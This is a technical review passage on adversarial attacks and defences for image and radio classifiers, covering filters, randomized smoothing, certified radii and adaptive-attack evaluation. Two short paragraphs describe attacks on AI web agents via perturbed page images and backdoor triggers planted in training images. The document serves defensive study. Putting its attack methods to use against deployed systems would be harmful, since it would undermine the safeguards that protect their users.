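Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the developers' published code. They ran PGD on ImageNet photographs with a limit of 4/255 and used BPDA to approximate the replacement step, which works well because the step changes only about 0.1 per cent of the pixels. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent, compared with 81 to 98 per cent in the original tests, where attackers did not know about the defence. When the attacker chose the wrong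 answer in advance, the attack succeeded in 97 per cent of cases. Because the defence is random, Athalye and Carlini counted a success only if the network gave the chosen answer in nine runs out of ten.

The system that failed included wavelet thresholding, so the result is direct evidence against relying on it, at least in this combination. The same re-evaluation covered a trained denoiser that was fully differentiable and used no randomness, and ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to 0 per cent.

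The input transformations that Guo and colleagues proposed also failed. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60 per cent in the original tests. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0 per cent with a perturbation whose Euclidean norm was 1 per cent of the image's, the smallest size that Guo and colleagues had considered.

A filter can make attacks harder even if accuracy still falls to 0 per cent. Niu and colleagues' undefended network misclassified nearly everything even at 1/255, so a filter that forced the attacker to use noise two or three times as strong could still score zero at 4/255. The length of the shortest successful perturbation is more informative, which is why the comparison of 14.8 with 15 pixels is strong evidence against the sparse Fourier defence.

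Recent tests have found a similar gap between unaware and informed attackers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents on web-shop pages, using noise strong enough to be visible. JPEG compression gave a robust accuracy of 40.0 per cent against an attacker who did not know about it, and 8.3 per cent against one who did. The paper's uncertainty ranges, 28 to 52 per cent and 2 to 17 per cent, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When the defence was to add random noise to the image, accuracy fell from 39.6 per cent against an unaware attacker to 12.1 per cent against an informed one.

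*Checkerboard* (2026) describes a different kind of attack, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training images so that the network later responds to it. Strong averaging of neighbouring pixels suppressed a checkerboard of single pixels. When the attacker made a small change in frequency by switching to squares two pixels wide, the attack succeeded in 72.6 per cent of cases despite averaging over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels. The attacker had to plant the pattern in moderately more training images, but did not have to make it stronger.

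### What a sound test requires

In 2017, hardly any developers tested their defence against an attack designed for it. By 2020 nearly all did, but Tramèr and colleagues still defeated or substantially weakened all 13 recent defences they examined. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. No single attack worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test.

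The main requirement for testing a filter against an attacker who knows it is that the attack should include the whole defence, especially its preprocessing. If a wavelet filter estimates its threshold from the image, the attack should include that estimate too, because the attacker can manipulate it. The test of Zheng and colleagues' WED with noise from its own network did not meet this requirement.

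The attack also needs a suitable measure of success. PGD increases the network's loss, but with some defences a higher loss does not reliably bring the input closer to a wrong answer, so even a perfect search would fail. Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping the attack as simple as possible, because it is easier to see why a simple attack failed, and trying several search methods, including some that do not use gradients.

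Athalye and colleagues add that the tester should report the worst result for each image across all attacks. If two attacks each fool the network on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50 per cent under either attack but zero against an attacker who can try both. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* follows this rule by scoring each page on the most damaging of three perturbations, one of which uses only low frequencies.

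They also object to artificial limits on the attack's computing power, such as allowing it fewer than several thousand steps. A filter that only slows the attack does not make the network more robust.

Developers often combine a filter with adversarial training, and the combination needs its own test. One defence from 2018 replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, and had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent after adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30 per cent, whereas adversarial training without the encoding achieved about 50 per cent. The developers had trained the network on a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several other combined defences.

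Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the techniques they defeated are worthless. Some versions might improve robustness, but their developers would need a strong test to show it, and even then a failed attack can't prove that no better one exists.

### When the attacker has limited knowledge

Defenders can reply that these tests assume too much about the attacker. Few real attackers have the network's weights, and many do not know there is a filter. Some can only submit an image and see the network's answer, and a company may limit how often they do so.

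Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, tested this argument with attackers who see only the network's final answer. They placed various preprocessors in front of a ResNet-18 and measured the average L2 length of the perturbations that one attack, HopSkipJump, needed to change the answer:

| Preprocessor | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
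|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing, 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Trained denoiser (SwinIR) | 24.4 | 10.5 |

Ordinary preprocessing gave considerable protection against an attacker who was unaware of it and wasted many queries on changes that never reached the network. This attacker's perturbations did not get much smaller after about 10,000 queries, and they never became as small as those of an attacker who knew about the preprocessing.

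Cropping works like the filter H in the linear case, except that it keeps a set of pixels instead of frequencies. The crop keeps 77 per cent of the pixels, so if the unaware attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, the perturbation should be about 14 per cent longer than the informed attacker's (1/√0.77 ≈ 1.14). Across the attacks tested, it was 8 to 16 per cent longer. The informed attacker needed no more noise than without cropping, as expected for a network trained on images of the cropped size.

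JPEG compression made the informed attacker's task easier than it was with no preprocessor, probably because rounding can turn a small change into a larger one. With the trained denoiser, even the informed attacker needed a perturbation nearly three times as long as without it. A stronger attack might reduce this advantage.

An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessor can often work it out. Sitawarin and colleagues did this by guessing a preprocessor and checking whether the system's answers agreed with the guess. On other people's models on Hugging Face, it took about 50 queries to identify a common resizing method, 52 for a crop and 70 for a JPEG setting. Without knowing the image size beforehand, it took 632 queries on average to identify the resizing method. This adds little to the thousands of queries that the attack itself needs, and the attacker has to do it only once for any number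 of images.

The method depends on the attacker's guesses including the right preprocessor. An elliptic filter would be an unusual choice, and its order, ripples and band edge can be combined in many ways. But the attacker hardly needs these details, because noise well inside the passband gets through whatever the exact design. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations defeated several defences that the attacker knew nothing about.

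Athalye and Carlini reject the unaware attacker as a standard, arguing that any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence. Carlini and a co-author had originally defined this attacker as extremely weak, to show that some defences fail even then. Athalye and colleagues hold that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and send the network queries.

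Even attackers who do not know about a filter can sometimes get past it. *VisualJevBench* (2026) applied JPEG compression, median filtering, resizing and colour reduction to successful black-box attacks on models that make decisions about images. These methods stopped only 18 to 28 per cent of the attacks. Median filtering did best, but in one task it turned 14 per cent of the correct decisions into wrong ones. The attacks came from a search that changes and recombines candidates, so filters designed for gradient noise may not work well against them.

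The defenders' reply is strongest when the attacker gets no feedback and has only one attempt, or when the noise was made for a different system. It is weak for a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can test perturbations on a private copy as many times as needed.

It also matters who acts first. A company that installs a filter gives every later attacker time to study it. If a speaker publishes a recording with protective noise, someone who wants to copy the voice can try one filter after another until one works. The speaker can prepare for the likely filters, but can't change the noise once the recording is published.

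## Filters combined with random noise, and what can be proved

Testing a defence against an informed attacker cannot rule out a better attack. Randomized smoothing comes with a proof that covers every attack up to a certain small L2 length. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Adding a filter does not necessarily invalidate the proof.

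### The certified radius

Suppose that the added noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independently in every input value. The classifier gives its most likely answer for a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up for a share p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority answer stays the same under every perturbation with an L2 length below

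R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90 per cent of Gaussian values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that still gives the right answer on 90 per cent of the noisy copies. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of copies in one direction. The share of correct answers falls fastest if the class boundary is flat and perpendicular to that direction. With two classes, the share after the shift is then

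Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.2 lowers the share from 90 to 68.5 per cent at worst. One of length 0.32 can lower it to 50 per cent, where the majority can change. The argument doesn't use gradients, so obfuscated gradients can't inflate the result. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier than these shares.

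In practice the defender has to estimate p_A from a sample, which leaves a small chance of error and limits the radius. If 10,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the defender can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ.

A radius of 0.32 is small. It lets the attacker change one colour value by 82 levels out of 255, or every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by a fifth of a level. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows perturbations 38 times as long. A larger radius requires more noise, which costs accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet. Certified accuracy here is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a proven radius at least as large as the one stated:

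| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

### A filter after the noise

The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, which may even be random. If the system adds the noise first and then filters each copy, the filter counts as part of the classifier, and the formula for the radius stays the same. The theorem therefore also applies to filters that have no guarantee of their own, such as hard thresholding, BayesShrink with thresholds estimated from the image, or FIRM's random coefficients.

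The filter can enlarge the radius by making the noisy copies easier to classify. If it raised p_A from 0.9 to 0.99 and lowered p_B to 0.01, the radius would grow from 0.32 to 0.58.

Wavelet thresholding looks well suited to this task because the noise that the defender adds satisfies the assumptions of Donoho's theory, which adversarial noise may not. But with a σ of 0.25, or 64 levels, the universal threshold for a 224 by 224 channel would be 1.16. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no first-level Haar detail coefficient of the clean image can exceed 1, so the filter would delete practically all of the finest detail. BayesShrink's lower thresholds would keep more of the detail but also more of the noise.

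### A filter before the noise

If the filter comes first, the perturbation passes through it before the system adds noise, so the guarantee depends on how much the filter can lengthen the perturbation. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* that if the filter never increases the L2 distance between two inputs by more than a factor K, the certified radius of the whole system is at least R/K.

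An elliptic filter with a gain of at most 1 has K = 1, so the full radius holds. The same is true of soft thresholding with an orthonormal wavelet and fixed thresholds, which never moves two inputs further apart. Hard thresholding has no finite K because its output jumps, so this method cannot certify a radius for it. In the earlier checkerboard example, thresholding with a universal threshold estimated from the image more than quadrupled the length of a perturbation, which would reduce a radius of 0.32 to at most about 0.07.

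A smaller K does not automatically make a system more robust. Halving the amplitude of every input gives K = 0.5 and formally doubles R/K, but it also makes the added noise twice as strong relative to the signal, which lowers p_A.

If the filter g is linear, it turns the perturbation δ into g(δ), so the answer is safe whenever ‖g(δ)‖ is below R. With R = 0.32 and the elliptic filter from the worked design, a 6 kHz tone is provably harmless up to an L2 length of about 37, but a 2 kHz tone only up to about 0.36. The filter therefore stretches the certified region towards the frequencies it blocks and does almost nothing for the others. Researchers have also stretched the region by changing the noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that equal Gaussian noise in every direction certifies only a round region, while asymmetric noise can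 certify other shapes.

The linear classifier shows why the order of filter and noise matters. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves a linear classifier's answers unchanged and that the certified radius equals the true distance to the class boundary. In the earlier example, a filter that kept a quarter of the energy of the weights and 90 per cent of the image's margin raised this distance from 1 to 1.8. The certified radius is also 1.8 if the filter comes after the noise, but if the filter comes first, R/K is only 0.9, although the attacker still needs a perturbation of size 1.8. The radius is smaller because the noise reaches the classifier unfiltered, including at frequencies where the filter blocks any perturbation, and makes the answers less certain than necessary.

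### Radio signals

A radio transmitter encodes data by varying the strength, phase or frequency of a wave, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. Zhang and colleagues tested filtered smoothing on a network that recognises 11 kinds of modulation. An attacker can broadcast a perturbation that makes the network misidentify the modulation.

These signals seem to suit a low-pass filter because the clean ones had most of their energy at low frequencies, while FGSM and PGD perturbations were spread widely across frequencies. The filter was a second-order Butterworth, chosen because higher orders would shift the waveform more in time. It lets through 24 per cent of the amplitude at twice its cut-off frequency, so it cuts off far more gradually than the elliptic filter in the worked design. A sharper filter would remove more noise just above the cut-off, but its uneven delays might distort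 the phase changes that carry the data.

The benefit varied between modulations. Zhang and colleagues found that, with a low cut-off, the filter kept 67 per cent of the signal's energy and 41 per cent of the perturbation's for BPSK, a kind of phase modulation. For single-sideband voice transmission, it kept only 10 per cent of the signal's energy but 50 per cent of the perturbation's, which made the perturbation stronger relative to the signal.

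The main experiments used 220,000 short recordings, ranging from almost pure static to very clear reception. The defence raised accuracy by an average of 19.37 per cent under FGSM and 18.21 per cent under PGD, presumably meaning percentage points. Adversarial training and training with added noise also helped against the weakest attacks but lost their effect as the perturbations grew, while the filtered system kept much of its advantage. Accuracy on clean signals reportedly improved too, but the paper's text contains no figures for this.

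These gains probably did not come simply from the filter removing the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues chose a cut-off of 20, on a scale where 64 lets everything through, because it gave the best accuracy. But they found that a filter with a cut-off above 15 removes about the same share of signal and perturbation. Training the network on filtered signals may explain much of the improvement, since they attribute about 20 per cent to this step alone. They also do not say that the attacker took the filter into account, so the gains may not hold against an attacker who does.

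A certified radius would avoid that problem, but the paper contradicts itself on whether the filter improves it. According to the abstract and conclusion, filtered smoothing beats both adversarial training and plain smoothing. In the results section, however, plain smoothing "consistently outperforms other models", and the version with the filter after the noise beats adversarial training. The theorems hold either way, but the experiment is weak evidence that a filter makes the certificates stronger.

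### Noise and bilateral filtering

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add Gaussian noise to an image and then smooth it repeatedly with a bilateral filter. This filter is neither a wavelet filter nor an elliptic one. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a neighbour's weight falls with its distance and with its difference in brightness:

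weight = exp(−d²/2σ_s²) · exp(−b²/2σ_r²)

Here d is the distance, b is the difference in brightness, and σ_s and σ_r set how quickly the weight falls. With σ_r = 0.05, used in most passes, a difference of 8 levels out of 255 multiplies the weight by 0.82, and a difference of 50 levels multiplies it by 0.0005. The filter therefore smooths small variations and keeps strong edges, much as wavelet thresholding does.

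Stalder and colleagues explain the combination geometrically. They treat all images within the attacker's size limit as a ball around the clean image, in which the images the network misclassifies form a region. Holding the volume of this region fixed, they ask which shape would suit the attacker best.

An ideal filter pulls every altered image back towards the clean one. An attack can get past it only if the region of errors reaches almost to the centre of the ball, and since the region's volume is limited, it has to be a thin filament. Random noise makes such a filament nearly useless to the attacker, because the noise pushes the attacked image out of it sideways. The best shape against noise is a compact lump around the attacked image, near the edge of the ball. To get past both defences, an attack would need a region that is thick and close to the centre, which takes more volume.

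This makes it plausible that the two defences complement each other, but does not prove that their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. An ideal filter would leave clean images unchanged and shrink every deviation, but real filters do neither. Stalder and colleagues also describe their conclusions about the shape of the regions as qualitative and untested.

The tests of filters combined with random noise used CIFAR-10 and EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.18, or 46 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. The attacks used APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, and limited changes to the image to about 8/255 in the L-infinity norm or 0.51 in the L2 norm.

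| Test | No defence | Filter | Noise | Noise and filter | Noise and filter, 50 passes | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.5% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 67.9% | 67.4% | 71.0% |
| FGSM | 3.5% | 10.0% | 22.8% | 33.9% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| APGD, L-infinity | 0.2% | 1.0% | 25.5% | 36.5% | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| PGD, averaged over noise | 0.2% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 18.9% | 30.8% | 40.3% |
| APGD, L2 | 1.3% | 11.9% | 49.6% | 58.5% | 65.1% | 58.6% |
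| C&W | 0.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% | 47.2% | 56.6% | 20.9% |

The filter and the noise were both used in training and testing, with ten filter passes unless the table gives another number. Under APGD with the L-infinity limit, the gains from using each alone add up to 26 points, while using both together gained 36. The combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains under all five attacks except the L2 attack.

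A simpler explanation for this result than geometry is that two defences together need not raise accuracy by the sum of their separate gains, even if they work in the same way. If a perturbation is more than twice as strong as it needs to be to fool the network, a filter that halves its effective strength leaves accuracy near zero and seems useless. Once random noise has made the network more tolerant, the same filter can let it classify many images correctly.

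Filtering before adding the noise was less robust than filtering afterwards under all five attacks, giving 28.1 per cent instead of 36.5 per cent under APGD. The geometric theory could not predict which order would be more robust.

On Imagenet10, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the combination had no such advantage. The noise was stronger there, and the attack's L-infinity limit was about 4/255. Under APGD, the undefended network scored 10.9 per cent, the filter alone 27.0, the noise alone 38.2 and the noise followed by the filter 37.9. Stalder and colleagues suspect that each part already worked so well that little was left to gain.

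### How strong were the informed attacks?

The fourth row of the table is the most relevant to an informed attacker, because that attack averages the gradient over two draws of the noise at each step. It reduced the 50-pass system from 47.3 to 30.8 per cent. Part of the drop may come from using 50 steps instead of 10, since the adversarially trained network, which has no random noise to average over, also fell by 8 points. In the SpeakerGuard study, averaging over even 50 draws overstated the robustness of a random defence, so 30.8 per cent may also be too high.

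Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack, TABPDA, which leaves out the noise and computes the gradient on an image passed only through the bilateral filter. They argue that this image is the average output of the whole preprocessor, because the noise averages to zero. This is only an approximation, because the bilateral filter is not linear. It would be exact for an elliptic filter, which is linear and so gives the same result whether one averages before or after filtering.

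The attack took only ten steps and was weaker than APGD even against the undefended network, whose accuracy on Imagenet10 was 16.1 per cent under this attack and 10.9 per cent under APGD. Withstanding it is therefore only modest evidence of robustness.

In a further comparison, larger networks that combined the preprocessor with adversarial training did better than adversarial training alone under all four attacks, by at least 5.5 points at the usual limits on perturbation size. The advantage grew with perturbation size under APGD but not under TABPDA. Stalder and colleagues suspect that obfuscated gradients produced the extra advantage under APGD and that the rest is real.

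They do not give a certified radius. A majority vote over many noisy copies of the image would provide one, but it would not help much against perturbations of the size they tested. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 on a 32 by 32 colour image allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 1.74, which is 9.7 times the standard deviation of their noise. A vote over 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.2 times that standard deviation.

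Much of this may carry over to wavelet thresholding applied after the noise, because it also smooths small variations and preserves edges. An elliptic filter would fit the geometric argument less well, since it leaves parts of the passband at full strength and so does not shrink every deviation. Soft thresholding also fails to shrink some deviations when the coefficients are large. The experiments used neither filter, so the size of any gain is unknown.

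### The best adversarially trained networks

The usual benchmark is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published models and records stronger attacks where they exist. In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy it listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71 per cent. The network was a WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, and its clean accuracy was 93.68 per cent.

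Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy too. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the ten most robust networks on this list were on average 5.85 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier.

Stalder and colleagues trained networks of the same family with their preprocessor. "Averaged" again means that the attack averages over the random noise, which would make no difference to a network without any:

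| Network, adversarially trained | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 90.12% | 64.40% | |
| with noise and filter | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 93.04% | 71.41% | |
| with noise and filter | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | |

Under standard AutoAttack, their largest network beats the WideResNet-94-16 by 0.6 points. Under the averaged version, which is the fairer test of a random defence, it is 0.7 points behind, and its clean accuracy is 3.6 points lower. The preprocessor's clearest benefit is that this network needed only about 35 per cent as much computation to train. Its effect on robustness shrinks as networks improve. Under the averaged attack, it added 6.5 points to the smaller network and 1.6 to the larger one, although the larger one also trained on a third as many synthetic images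 as its counterpart without the preprocessor.

Such a lead can vanish when the attack is adapted to the defence, as happened with MeanSparse, another entry on the leaderboard. In an adversarially trained network, MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of the internal features from their mean, much as thresholding suppresses small wavelet coefficients. Added to the WideResNet-94-16, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. An attack that used BPDA to get around the added step reduced this to 73.10 per cent, slightly lower than without MeanSparse. On another network, MeanSparse raised accuracy from 71.07 to 72.08 per cent, and the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94 per cent.
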